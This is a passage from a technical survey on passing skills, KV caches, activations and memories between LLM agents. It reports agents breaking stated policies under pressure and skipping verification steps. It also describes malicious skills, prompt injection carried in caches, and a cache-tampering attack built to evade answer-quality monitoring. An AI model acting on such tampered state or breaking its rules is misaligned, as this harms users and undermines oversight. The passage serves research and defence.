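Transferring a skill to another model can also lower performance. *SkillGen* (2026) made 120 comparisons in which one model used another's skill. Performance rose by more than five points in 42% of them and fell in 30%. The strongest models did not always write the most useful skills. *WikiSkill* (2026) reports that skills from the small Qwen-3.5-4B lowered its own score on a set of document questions from 30.2% to 28.5%, but raised a larger Qwen model's score from 42.1% to 52.9%. Combining experience from several models may help, because it filters out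 workarounds that suit only one of them. In *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), skills from mixed sources reached 73.1% accuracy, against 36.0% to 59.4% for skills from a single model. The same study found that a skill for handling PDF files lost 4.8 to 7.5 points when an agent applied it to a different job role.

The method a model uses to write skills also affects how useful they are to other models. *OpenSkill* (2026) gave four weaker models skills that Claude Opus 4.6 had produced by three methods, and with the skills from one method they performed worse than with no skill.

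In *Skill Transfer*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) took skills that helped a strong model and gave them, unchanged, to weaker ones. In six of eight cases, the weaker model did worse with the skill than without it. They then rewrote the skills for each weaker model. The table gives the share of tasks passed.

| Model | Tasks | No skill | Original skill | Rewritten skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Spreadsheets | 48.0% | 39.5% | 51.5% |
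| GPT-5.4-mini | Treasury documents | 21.4% | 14.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Data analysis | 77.3% | 81.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Spreadsheets | 15.5% | 25.5% | 48.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Treasury documents | 17.1% | 8.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Data analysis | 74.7% | 68.7% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Spreadsheets | 22.0% | 15.5% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Data analysis | 19.3% | 7.3% | 22.0% |

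They attribute this to strong models filling in steps that the skill leaves out, such as inspecting a spreadsheet before editing it. In one run, GPT-4.1-mini recalculated a workbook and treated the absence of an error message as sufficient, without reopening the file to check the cells it had changed.

To compare two runs, Lan and colleagues label each step with a general role, such as "validate", and a more specific name. They line the steps up in order and add up the differences. A pair costs nothing if both labels match, 0.5 if only the role matches, 0.75 if only the specific name matches, and 1 if neither does. Each step without a partner costs 1. They take the alignment with the lowest total and divide by the number of steps in both runs:

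distance = (cost of paired steps + number of unpaired steps) / (*m* + *n*)

Suppose a strong model opens a workbook, inspects it, writes a formula, checks the result and saves. A weak model opens the workbook, writes the same formula and saves. Three steps match exactly and two have no match, so the distance is 2 / (5 + 3) = 0.25.

The original spreadsheet skill made GPT-5.4-mini work more like the strong model. Its average distance from that model fell from 0.227 to 0.111, but its pass rate also fell, from 48.0% to 39.5%. Similar steps are therefore poor evidence of coherence, and the receiving agent's results need a separate check.

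Lan and colleagues used the comparison to find missing or badly executed steps, and had another model edit the skill to spell them out. They repeated this up to six times and kept the version that did best on a separate set of tasks. The rewritten skills beat both the originals and no skill in all eight cases, although the smallest gain over no skill was one question in 70. The rewritten skills also raised the strong model's own score on spreadsheets from 67.5% to between 76.5% and 81.3%, so it too had been skipping some of those steps. The method needs a strong model that can already do the task, and it cannot give the weaker model an ability it lacks.

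This seems to conflict with SkillsBench, where GPT-5.4 Mini gained 11.5 points. The two studies used different harnesses, tasks and skills, and SkillsBench selected its tasks partly because skills helped with them. Anyone who adopts a public skill would do well to compare runs with and without it, using their own model and harness.

### Malicious skills in public collections

An author can also write a skill to harm the person who installs it. *MalSkillBench* (2026) describes three places for harmful content: the description, which can mislead the agent into choosing the skill; the instructions, which can make the agent act against its user's wishes; and scripts, which can run harmful code directly.

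Researchers have searched large public collections for malicious skills. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) processed 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630. Of these, 80% combined at least three separate weaknesses or attack techniques. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills and flagged 620. A manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious, about one in 375 of those scanned. Both counts are minimums, since a scanner can miss a malicious skill, and neither shows how many people installed one.

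The same results show why automatic vetting is difficult. The scanner in *MalSkills* wrongly flagged only about one harmless skill in 680, but harmless skills are so common that more than a third of its warnings were false. A scanner can therefore appear more precise on a test set with equal numbers of harmless and malicious skills than in a real collection. Test sets also draw heavily on certain sources. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) takes 3,944 of its malicious examples from one earlier dataset and only 157 from the collection of 98,380 public skills.

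Several public registries check the skills they list. ClawHub uses its own moderation system and the malware scanner VirusTotal, and Skills.sh uses three outside security services. *MalSkills* still found 262 previously unreported malicious skills in these two registries and a third that also claims to run security checks. The checks may have kept out other malicious skills, but nobody knows how many.

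Signing would address a different problem from scanning. A signature would reveal later changes to a skill's files, as it does for a mobile agent's code, though an agent that revises its own skills would need a new signature each time. An attacker can also sign a malicious skill, so a valid signature helps only if the user has some reason to trust the signer. The figures above measure scanning and don't estimate what signing would prevent.

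Limiting a skill's tools offers protection even when vetting fails. Pang and colleagues keep separate skills for deployment, database work and reading logs, and supply only the tools each task needs, though not every limit is enforced outside the model. If the harness for the invoice routine let an agent draft payments but not send them, a malicious skill could still prepare a transfer to a fraudster's account, but a person would have to approve it.

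## Passing internal activations from one language model to another

An agent receives a skill as text, which its model has to process before it can act. Some researchers instead pass on numbers that another model has already computed, which is "shared activation" in the literal sense. They transfer either activation vectors or a KV cache, to save computation or to keep information that a model loses when it puts its conclusions into words.

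### Replacing one vector in mid-computation

A language model splits text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and runs them through a stack of layers. Every layer updates one activation vector per token, and the last token's vector at the top layer determines what comes next. The method in *Communicating Activations Between Language Model Agents*, by Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li of Harvard, changes one of these vectors:

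1. Model A processes its prompt up to layer *k* and stops.
2. Model B processes its own prompt up to layer *j* and pauses.
3. A program takes the last token's vector from each model, **a** from A and **b** from B, and replaces **b** with *f*(**a**, **b**).
4. B continues from layer *j* + 1 and generates its answer.

Ramesh and Li tried three versions of *f*:

- sum: *f*(**a**, **b**) = **a** + **b**
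- mean: *f*(**a**, **b**) = (**a** + **b**) / 2
- replace: *f*(**a**, **b**) = **a**

They also trained a matrix *W* for models whose vectors differ too much. It converts A's vectors into B's format, so that *W***a** replaces **a**. The training used 3,072 sentences of web text and minimised the squared distance between *W***a** and **b** when both models processed the same sentence. Each pair of models needs its own *W*, but the same *W* can be used for new tasks.

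In one test, A's prompt said that Alice was at the Acropolis of Athens, and B had to name the country she was in. With two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, B answered 2% of such questions correctly without any message, 77% with a text message from A, and 83% when A's vector replaced its own. A single copy given both prompts scored 86%. With a smaller Llama model, replacing B's vector scored 78%, but adding the two vectors scored only 34%, perhaps because the sum is about twice as long as the vectors B normally handles. Ramesh and Li chose layer 26 for both models after trying many combinations on this game and one other, so these scores probably overstate the method's accuracy a little.

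They then gave the same questions to two different Llama models and compared replacement with a two-round debate in text. Replacement scored higher on five of seven question sets, the same on law, and lower on school arithmetic (64% against 75%). The "27% improvement" in the paper's abstract matches the result on formal logic, where accuracy rose ten percentage points, from 37% to 47%. The smaller model alone scored 0% on law and 11% on biology, although guessing on these four-option questions should give about 25%. The marking required an exact match, so it probably rejected many answers for their format. Some of the gain may therefore come from better-formatted answers rather than from knowledge that A passed to B.

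To send a text message of *M* tokens, A must run through all its layers *M* times, and B must then process *M* extra tokens. To send a vector, A runs once, through *k* layers, and B's input stays the same length. Ramesh and Li estimate that this takes less than a quarter of the compute that text does. Their formulas assume that the whole prompt is processed again for every new token, which a KV cache avoids, so the reduction in an ordinary system would probably be smaller. The method also requires access to both models' internals, which companies that offer a model only through an API do not provide.

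### Agent Primitives

Jin, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Primitives*, pass on much more than one vector. They observe that most systems with several agents repeat a few patterns of cooperation, and they turn three of these into reusable blocks:

- Review: a solver drafts an answer, a critic looks for errors, and the solver revises.
- Voting and Selection: several solvers work separately, and a selector combines their results.
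- Planning and Execution: a planner breaks the task into steps, and executors carry them out.

Inside a block, the agents exchange KV caches. For example, when a planner finishes and an executor is about to start, the program computes a cache for the executor's role instructions and appends the planner's whole cache to it. Keys encode each token's position, so the program adjusts the planner's keys to place its text after the executor's instructions. The executor then generates its answer from the combined cache. When Jin and colleagues left out the position adjustment, one 70-billion-parameter model's score on a programming test fell from 85.3% to 31.1%.

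A separate model, GPT-5.2, chooses and arranges the blocks for each question, using 45 earlier system designs as a guide. On eight sets of questions, this raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 58.8% to 75.3%, while agents that exchanged text averaged 66.1%. The gains of 12.0 to 16.5 points reported in the paper's abstract cover only the three Qwen3 models; the two larger models gained 6.3 and 6.6 points. The blocks needed roughly a quarter to a third of the tokens and time of text-based agents, but 1.3 to 1.6 times as much as a single agent.

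It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the caches. Jin and colleagues ran each block with text and with caches on a mathematics contest, and caches did better by 10.0 to 13.4 points, or three to four of the contest's 30 problems. This is odd because their method assumes that continuing from a cache is nearly equivalent to continuing from the text behind it. Caches may have done better because they cover everything the first agent processed, while a text message contains only what it wrote. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (Deng, Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a controlled study by Wenzel in which internal messages matched text but never beat it.

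A block is a reusable procedure, consisting of role instructions and an arrangement of agents. The agents build new caches for every question, and the library of earlier designs stores none of them. All the agents in a system ran the same model.

### The size of a cache

A cache holds one key and one value for each token, at every layer and in every key-value head (a part of the layer that stores its own keys and values). For a model with 32 layers and 8 such heads, each 128 numbers wide, at 2 bytes a number, one token takes

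2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. A history of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.3 gigabytes. The same history as English text, at roughly four characters a token, takes about 40 kilobytes, some 33,000 times less. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the text arrives in about 3 milliseconds and the cache in about 105 seconds. Some newer models compress their caches, which narrows the gap.

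Sharing a cache therefore makes most sense between agents on the same machine or in the same data centre. *KVCOMM* (2025) reports that three agents sharing caches on one graphics processor processed their input about 6.7 times faster on average.

### Transfer between different models

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, but different models generally need a learned conversion. Different models may have different numbers of layers and heads. Even if their caches have the same shape, the same values can play different roles in each model.

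Deng and colleagues tested this with missing facts. One copy of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B processed a passage that contained a short answer. A second copy received the question and the same passage with the answer blanked out. The second copy answered 18% of the questions on its own and 66.5% when given the full passage. With access to the first copy's cache as well as its own, it answered 55.5% without any training. Small trained adapters raised this to 69.5%, a statistical tie with its full-passage score. But when the first model came from another family, GPT-Neo, the best score was 8.0%, and a cache without the answer did just as well.

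A cache can be very similar to the receiver's own and still be useless. Deng and colleagues replaced the receiver's keys with the most similar ones that the same model had produced for other texts. These had a cosine similarity of 0.826 to the originals, where 1 means the same direction, yet the model answered no questions correctly. The model scores every key against the current query and gives most weight to the highest scores, so a small change in the keys can shift that weight to the wrong token. Activation vectors do not go through this scoring before the next layer uses them, and they tolerated more error. Replacing them worked between copies of one model, although the experimenters supplied the right position and picked the layer.

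Activation vectors also failed between model families in Deng and colleagues' test, whereas Ramesh and Li had reported gains between Llama, Qwen and Gemma models without converting the activations. Ramesh and Li gave both models the whole question, so the receiver could often answer it alone. Deng and colleagues withheld the answer from the receiver, which makes theirs the better test of whether a fact has passed from one model to the other.

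A learned conversion can do better. In *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2026), a widely cited method, trained adapters merge one model's cache with another's when both have processed the same input. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models*, went further and replaced the receiver's own processing of the context. They worked with Llama-3.2, Gemma-3 and Qwen-3 models of 3 to 4 billion parameters:

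1. The source model processes the context and produces a cache.
2. For each token, a small network selects several trained translators and blends their outputs into keys and values for some of the target model's layers.
3. The target model computes its remaining layers from these.
4. It then processes the question and answers.

The choice of layers is a compromise. An error in an early layer spreads through all the later ones, but translating late leaves the target model fewer layers in which to correct errors. On questions with fixed answer options, the target models averaged 57.6% accuracy with translated caches, which was 95% of their score with their own caches. The best earlier method in the comparison reached 39.1%. On questions whose answers had to be extracted from a passage, the models scored about a fifth higher with translated caches than with their own. Faithful copying cannot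 explain this improvement, so the training may also have taught the target models how to phrase their answers.

Other methods relax different requirements. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) blends the caches of a larger and a smaller model without training, provided the caches have identical dimensions and both models process the same prompt. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) addresses models that split text into different tokens and have different evidence. This is closer to real teamwork, where an agent needs a message because another agent has information it lacks.

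### A cache from before a model update

Three weeks after a company stores a cache of the invoice routine, its agents might be running on a newer version of the model. The cache still contains numbers computed with the old weights. The new model compares its own queries with those old keys, and any error at one layer alters the input to the next.

Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, tried this with four real updates. They filled a context of about 32,000 tokens with short records and asked the new model to look some of them up. The last column gives the share of the new model's correct answers that became wrong when it used the old cache.

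| Update | New model, own cache | New model, old cache | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 90.6% | 4.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 97.9% | 97.9% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 25.5% | 31.3% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 55.2% | 13.0% | 78.3% |

An old cache therefore does not always fail, but an average can mislead. In the third row, the old cache corrected 24 wrong answers but also made 13 of the 49 right answers wrong. The same DeepSeek update also produced errors on questions in ordinary language. One question asked where Thomas E. Noell's father had died. With its own cache, the new model answered Washington, which the source text linked to the father, but with the old cache it answered St. Louis, which the text linked to the son. A similar mistake in the invoice routine could match a supplier with another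 supplier's bank account.

Tao and colleagues also found that a cache can carry a way of answering as well as facts. DeepSeek's base model has had no training in following instructions. When the researchers gave it the records and an instruction to return only the requested value, it typically restated the question and scored 0%. When they gave it the cache that the instruction-trained model had produced from the same text, it scored 91% on contexts of about 2,000 tokens, with no change to its weights. This is the nearest result to reactivating behaviour through activations alone, although the behaviour was only a rule about the form of an answer.

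Smaller updates to a model can also make its old cache unreliable. *CacheReforge* (Cao, Mu and colleagues, 2026) studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that let an operator keep adjusting a model after release. As the number of updates grew, the output with an old cache generally drifted further from the output with a fresh one, and reusing the old cache could erase most of what the model had gained from the updates. The old cache was good enough in 37 of the 72 update conditions. Recomputing some of the affected layers was enough in another 18, and the remaining 17 required recomputing all of them.

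An operator cannot tell from the stored numbers which case applies. A harness can reduce the risk by recording which model version produced the cache and keeping the original text. It can then rebuild the cache after an update or an incomplete rollback.

Corrections also require the text. Deleting a wrong entry from a text file removes it completely, but a cache can retain its influence because the model computed every later token's keys and values while the entry was still visible. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid outdated records in a cache and then asked questions whose answers depended on them. In one example, the hidden record named the creator of a comic character, and the question asked who had employed that creator. Qwen3-32B still answered 82.3% of such questions correctly, compared with 41.3% when the researchers deleted the records from the text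 and recomputed the cache. If Agent B discovered that the note about a supplier's new bank account was fraudulent, hiding the note's cache entries could leave some of its influence in place.

### Messages that people cannot read

A finance manager can open a skill or a handoff note and look for a suspicious bank account, but a cache is a file of numbers. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey of these methods, describes such messages as opaque vectors that people need extra tools to interpret. It also reports that designers tend to keep text for final answers and justifications, and use internal messages for communication between agents. An agent can receive a harmful instruction in one of these internal messages. According to *LCGuard* (2026), safety checks usually look at an agent's written output or tool calls, so they do not restrict what it sends through a cache.

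Caches may also make prompt injection more effective. Jin and colleagues placed an extra instruction to answer in Chinese halfway through a long document. An agent that received the document as text followed the instruction 15.6% of the time, compared with 73.3% for one that received a cache. They count this as an advantage because the instruction was part of the task, but the same sensitivity could help an attacker who hides an instruction in the middle of a long email.

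An attacker with access to the cache can disrupt an agent without writing an instruction. *KVMARK* (2026) describes an attack by Wang and colleagues on agents that pass caches to one another. The attacker collects pairs of caches, one from a normal run and one from a run disrupted by a malicious text, and averages the differences between them. Adding this average to a clean cache reproduces the effect of the malicious text, which appears nowhere in the new run. Changing only the values, not the keys, altered accuracy by less than one percentage point, so someone monitoring the quality of answers would probably miss the attack. *KVMARK* also cites work by Brito and Baquero on a system that sends a short readable statement alongside the cache. An attacker can alter the cache and leave the statement intact, so a person who checks the text will find nothing wrong.

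Passing activations between models can cause harm even without an attacker. *Latent-in-the-Middle* (2026) found that converters trained for accuracy can change which requests the receiving model refuses, so a good question-answering score is not evidence that the transfer preserved the model's safety behaviour.

People cannot read a cache directly, but software can recover some of its contents. *Latent-in-the-Middle* reports that someone with access to a cache can reconstruct the prompt behind it, even after the cache has been converted for another model. *LCGuard* warns that private material may remain recoverable after several agents have passed it on. A cache is therefore a poor place for secrets. The same techniques might let an auditor see what an agent had processed, but they might not reveal whether an attacker later changed the numbers in the cache, since no prompt produced that change.

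Other attempts at interpretation recover much less. *HyLaT* (2026) examined vectors that agents had sent while working on five sets of questions and found that they clustered by subject. From the clusters, an auditor could learn that a message concerned medicine, but not what it recommended. Ramesh and Li suggest translating a vector by observing what it leads the receiving model to believe, but leave this for future research.

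The defences against tampering resemble those for mobile agents. *Vision Wormhole* (2026) summarises a scheme that attaches an authenticated record of the sender, session and message to each cache. *KVMARK* proposes a watermark that breaks if someone alters the numbers. Either could expose a change made on the way from Agent A to Agent B, but neither can show that the contents are true, just as a signature on a fare or a skill cannot.

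If both agents run the same model version, Agent B's harness could recompute the cache from the original text and compare it with the cache it received. Checking every cache would cancel the saving in computation, but random checks would preserve most of the saving and catch a sender who tampered often. The finance manager could also read the text.

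## An experiment that swapped memories between agents

A person can read all of Agent A's notes and still not know how they will affect Agent B. Agent B might pick up a few facts about suppliers, or it might start to work the way Agent A did. One way to find out is to give an agent another agent's memories, keep its self-description the same, and see what changes. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues did this in a simulated social network (*Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, 2026).

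### Fifty agents without a task

The network had fifty agents, all running the same Qwen model. Each had a memory store that it wrote itself and a persona, which was a fixed description of a fictional person. The persona was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a harness places before everything else. The agents could post on a public feed, send private messages or join group workspaces, and a heartbeat woke any agent that had been inactive for 30 minutes. At first each agent contacted many of the others, but within 65 hours contact had narrowed to a few regular pairs.

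In a separate world, Alisch and colleagues added one agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. The harness saved complete copies of the agents at intervals, and the researchers gave these copies 40 tasks, scored on 105 measures. The authoritarian agent's scores lay about 14 standard deviations outside the ordinary population, so a shift towards those scores would be easy to detect.

They then swapped memory stores between saved copies, pairing the authoritarian agent with each of twenty ordinary ones. The table gives the average distance from the centre of the ordinary population, on a scale where 1 is the farthest the authoritarian agent reached.

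| Persona | Memory store | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 0.187 |
| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 0.567 |
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian | 0.898 |

Authoritarian memories moved an ordinary agent 59% of the way from the first row to the last, and an authoritarian persona moved it 53%. Memories had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs, but the difference was small. All 20 pairs used the same authoritarian agent, so the result holds for many recipients but may not hold for other donors.

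### The transplant in a running world

For the live test, Alisch and colleagues restarted the authoritarian agent's world from its final state three times and let it run for 24 hours each time. One run was an unchanged control. In another, an ordinary agent kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory store and conversation history. In the third, the authoritarian agent kept its persona but received the ordinary agent's memory store and history.

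Before each action or decision to stop, an agent wrote a short passage of reasoning, which the researchers call its narration. They compared these passages with those of both agents in the control run.

| Persona | Memory and history | Actions | Items read | Similarity to authoritarian control | Similarity to ordinary control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | Authoritarian (control) | 0 | 0 | – | 0.01 |
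| Ordinary | Authoritarian | 0 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.01 |
| Ordinary | Ordinary (control) | 49 | 52 | 0.01 | – |
| Authoritarian | Ordinary | 4 | 9 | 0.06 | 0.22 |

The ordinary agent's similarity to its donor rose from 0.01 to 0.47, and the authoritarian agent's rose from 0.01 to 0.22. All 45 of the ordinary agent's narrations and all 43 of the authoritarian agent's were closer to the donor's control than to the agent's own control.

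The similarity score compares words. The method, called TF-IDF, turns each text into a list of numbers, one for each word. In its usual form, the number for a word is

(times the word appears in the text) × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word),

so a word that appears in every text counts for nothing and a rare word counts for a lot. The similarity of two lists **a** and **b** is the cosine of the angle between them:

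similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

Suppose one narration scores 2 for "quiet" and 1 for "rules", and another scores 1 for "rules" and 2 for "garden". They share only "rules", so their similarity is (1 × 1) / (√5 × √5) = 0.2. Two agents that make the same decision in different words can score close to 0, while "approve the payment" and "do not approve the payment" would score high.

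The authoritarian agent's silence makes the 0.47 score harder to interpret. That agent had stopped communicating before the original world ended, so the ordinary agent received a history that ended in inactivity, and then did nothing for 24 hours. It kept waking and writing narration, so the software had not broken down. But its inactivity is weak evidence of a transferred character, since a long record of doing nothing could make almost any agent stay inactive. Passages about having nothing to do are also likely to repeat the same words, which may be why this score is twice the other.

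The transplant in the other direction avoids that problem but had a weaker effect. The authoritarian agent became active again, but it took only 4 actions, compared with its donor's 49, and sent no messages.

The counts of 45 and 43 are also weaker evidence than they seem, because they come from one 24-hour run in each direction, not 88 separate trials. Each narration joins the history that the agent reads on its next turn, so one early imitation can lead to many later ones.

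### Two active agents

Alisch and colleagues repeated the exchange with Leonard and Jacquelynn, two agents that were still active. Each kept its account and persona but received the other's memory store and history. In the control run, Jacquelynn's account sent 53 messages addressed to particular agents, all to its regular partner. With Leonard's memories and history, it sent 1,148 such messages, 37% to Leonard's regular partners and 10% to its own.

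Leonard's account still answered his regular partner, Mary Taylor, because the transplant did not change the list of accounts it followed, which included hers. But it now wrote to her privately, as Jacquelynn would have done, instead of in public posts. Mary's behaviour also changed, although the experiment had not altered her. In the control run she addressed 574 messages to Leonard's account; after the exchange she addressed none to it and 30 to Jacquelynn's. Her messages therefore moved with Leonard's memories, but in much smaller numbers.

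To average over several accounts, the researchers calculated how far each one moved towards its donor:

donor-likeness = (after transplant − own control) / (donor's control − own control).

If an account sends 20% of its messages privately in its control run, its donor sends 80%, and the account sends 68% after the transplant, the index is (68 − 20) / (80 − 20) = 0.8. A negative value means the account moved away from its donor. The researchers also swapped the personas of Leonard and Jacquelynn but left their memories in place.

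| Measure | Memory and history exchanged (4 accounts) | Persona exchanged (2 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages sent privately | 0.93 | 0.13 |
| Wording of narration | 0.59 | −0.9 |
| Number of actions | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Number of items read | 0.9 | 1.0 |

In the table, a new persona changed how active an agent was about as much as new memories did, so Alisch and colleagues overstate the result when they write that agents with transplanted memories disregarded their persona. The agents' messages also stayed closer in wording to their own earlier messages than to the donor's, which the researchers attribute to the persona.

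Even an unchanged agent behaves differently from one run to the next, and these comparisons can't show by how much because each transplant has only one control run. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, a study of agents whose underlying model changes, Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) run every unaltered agent twice and count a difference as drift only if it exceeds the difference between those two runs.

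### Transferred behaviour or continued style

A language model continues the text it receives, and in a transplanted history the donor's turns appear as the recipient's own. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* that a model writing a new reply attends heavily to the words at the same position in its earlier replies. As the conversation grows, the model attends more to its earlier replies and less to the system prompt. This habit can hurt performance. Qwen3-8B's average score on eight agent tasks rose from 54.4 to 68.9 when the researchers cleared most of the history at intervals.

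This could explain most of the live result without any lasting change in the agent's character. The persona was in the system prompt, and the donor's narration filled the history. It is a weaker explanation for the tests on saved copies, where the researchers moved only the memory store and the agent answered set tasks. Even in those tests, the donor had written the memories in its own words.

Imitating a text can also change what an agent does. In *New Model, Old Habits*, Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave a small model the full history of a larger model's shopping sessions. The small model normally searched with short phrases, but after reading this history it wrote detailed queries, and in one example it bought the correct item where it had previously bought a wrong one. The larger model mentioned budgets and checks less often after it received the small model's history. Similarly,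 Agent B might stop checking purchase orders if Agent A's log showed it skipping that step.

Choi and colleagues reduced this copying by removing the reasoning from the history or replacing the history with summaries. But both edits lowered the small model's scores, perhaps because they removed useful information along with the habits. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark of long coding sessions, reports that compaction, which shortens the history, did not reliably reset an agent whose persona had drifted.

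Memories can change an agent's actions even when there is no conversation history to imitate. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored preferences such as impatience or concern about cost, then gave agents tasks to which those preferences did not apply. Across eight models, the preferences degraded the values agents passed to their tools at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral memories. The researchers refined their scenarios to provoke the effect, so the rates are probably lower in ordinary use.

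Together these studies make it likely that the transplants moved some behaviour as well as writing style. The choice of partners and of private messages also suggests this, since neither is a matter of wording. A more direct test would be to rewrite the donor's history in neutral language while keeping its facts and decisions. If the recipient still made the donor's choices, style could not fully explain them.

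These results don't settle the coherence question. The agents' world has no tasks, so the experiment measures how closely an agent resembles the donor, not how well it does the donor's work. An agent can become more like the donor and still perform worse. Lan and colleagues' spreadsheet skill, for example, made a weak model work more like a strong one but pass fewer tasks.

### Restoring an agent's self-description

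If memories carry behaviour, restoring an agent's old identity file may not undo the effects of an unwanted change to it. *Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini. The original self-description asked the agent to be careful, thorough and open about uncertainty. An edited version asked it to be concise, decisive and sparing with caveats. Under the edited version, the agent received five kinds of request from a user who valued speed, and it decided whether to store them as memories. Tallam then restored the original description and kept the memories.

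In each condition, the agent answered five questions, including whether to release an emergency security patch and what to do about a suspicious payment. A second model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers from 1 to 7.

| Condition | Decisive style | Thoroughness | Match with current self-description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
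| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, memories kept | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

Tallam measures what remained of the change with a hysteresis ratio, named after the way some materials keep part of a change after its cause has gone:

ratio = (score after restoring − original score) / (score before restoring − original score)

= (5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68.

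A ratio of 0 would mean a full return to the original behaviour, and a ratio of 1 would mean no return. About two-thirds of the shift towards a decisive style therefore survived. The ratio for thoroughness was 0.94.

The sample is very small. Every average is a multiple of 0.2, which is consistent with one answer to each of the five questions. If the judge had scored one of the five final answers two points lower for decisive style, the ratio would have been 0.60. Tallam calls the experiment preliminary.

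The design also leaves the cause uncertain. The user had told the agent to remember that speed mattered more than completeness, so an agent with the original description might have stored the same requests and given the same quick answers. Tallam did not test an agent that formed its memories under the original description. Without that comparison, the experiment shows that memories can outweigh a restored self-description, but not that the edited description had a lasting effect of its own. Either way, after restoring an identity file, the owner also needs to review what the agent stored while the edited version was in use.

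### State that is in force when the agent acts

An agent may be able to retrieve a rule and still act without it. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, call a piece of state active only if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next step, for example in its current input. A privacy rule in a memory store is retrievable, but it is not active until the harness loads it.

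A decision may need several pieces of state at once. Suppose the invoice agent has two rules: pass any invoice of €2,000 or more to a person, and compare the bank account with the supplier's file. If its harness loads the first rule on odd-numbered steps and the second on even-numbered steps, the agent can state either rule when asked on the right step, but it never makes a decision with both in its input.

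Perrier and Bennett propose two scores to expose this. An auditor logs which rules are active at each step, divides the log into short windows, and calculates

weak persistence = (windows in which each rule is active at some step) / (all windows)

strong persistence = (windows in which all rules are active at the same step) / (all windows).

With 2-step windows, the invoice agent scores 1 for weak persistence and 0 for strong. A third measure, the temporal gap ratio, compares how long a window must be to satisfy each condition. If both rules appear within 2 steps but appear together only within 6, the ratio is 3. The auditor repeats this from several starting points and takes the median.

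Perrier and Bennett also define a recovery score. They divide the difference from the intended state that remains after correction by the difference before correction, then subtract the result from 1, with a minimum score of 0. They offer all these measures as theory and report no results from real agents.

Tallam describes the 0.68 result as a case in which the parts of the agent's identity were present but not active together. That stretches the definition, because the restored self-description was in the model's input and Perrier and Bennett would therefore count it as active, even though the agent largely failed to follow it. Detecting a rule that was loaded but not followed requires a test of behaviour, since a log of what the harness loaded can only show whether a rule was missing.

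Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, reports a measured case of an agent's persona going missing from its system prompt. The agent, called Paul and running Claude Opus 4.5 on a modified version of OpenClaw, began to refer to Paul as someone else. The harness had included Paul's persona in the prompt when a session began but omitted it whenever the session resumed. The conversation history remained intact, including everything the agent had said as Paul.

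Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault in 40 sessions, each with between 1 and 15 automatic heartbeats after the persona had dropped out. In 37 of them, the agent treated Paul as another party, denied that it was in contact with the user, or sent a heartbeat code as its reply. None of this happened in 20 sessions that kept the persona in the system prompt. The history could sometimes preserve the persona. After a conversation with a person instead of a heartbeat, the agent kept its identity in all 20 sessions. In all ten sessions where Fraile Navarro put the persona back, the agent recovered its identity.

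In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, the agent returned to normal conversation after the user contradicted it. This recovery was often superficial. Fraile Navarro asked 18 seemingly recovered agents, including some from a further round of tests, "who am I talking to right now?" Only one answered as Paul, while all 17 agents whose persona had stayed in the system prompt did. He revised the scoring categories after coders disagreed, but the original categories gave a similar result (0 of 18 against 15 of 17). The experiment covers one model and one harness.

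Here the system prompt overrode the history, whereas in the live transplant the history largely overrode the persona in the system prompt. The experiments measured different things, since an agent can give the right name and still have another agent's habits. They don't show that any one layer of state always overrides another.

Asking an agent about its rules is also a poor test of whether it will follow them. Kang and colleagues first ask an agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure, and a separate model rates its commitment to the policy from 1 to 5. They then present the agent with a decision and push it to break the rule. They call it a "say-do gap" when an agent scores at least 4 for commitment and then breaks the rule. All three models promised to comply, but their decisions under pressure differed. An equivalent test for the invoice routine would send Agent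 B a €2,400 invoice with an urgent message from a manager and record whether it pays.

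## Moving a long-lived agent to another model or machine

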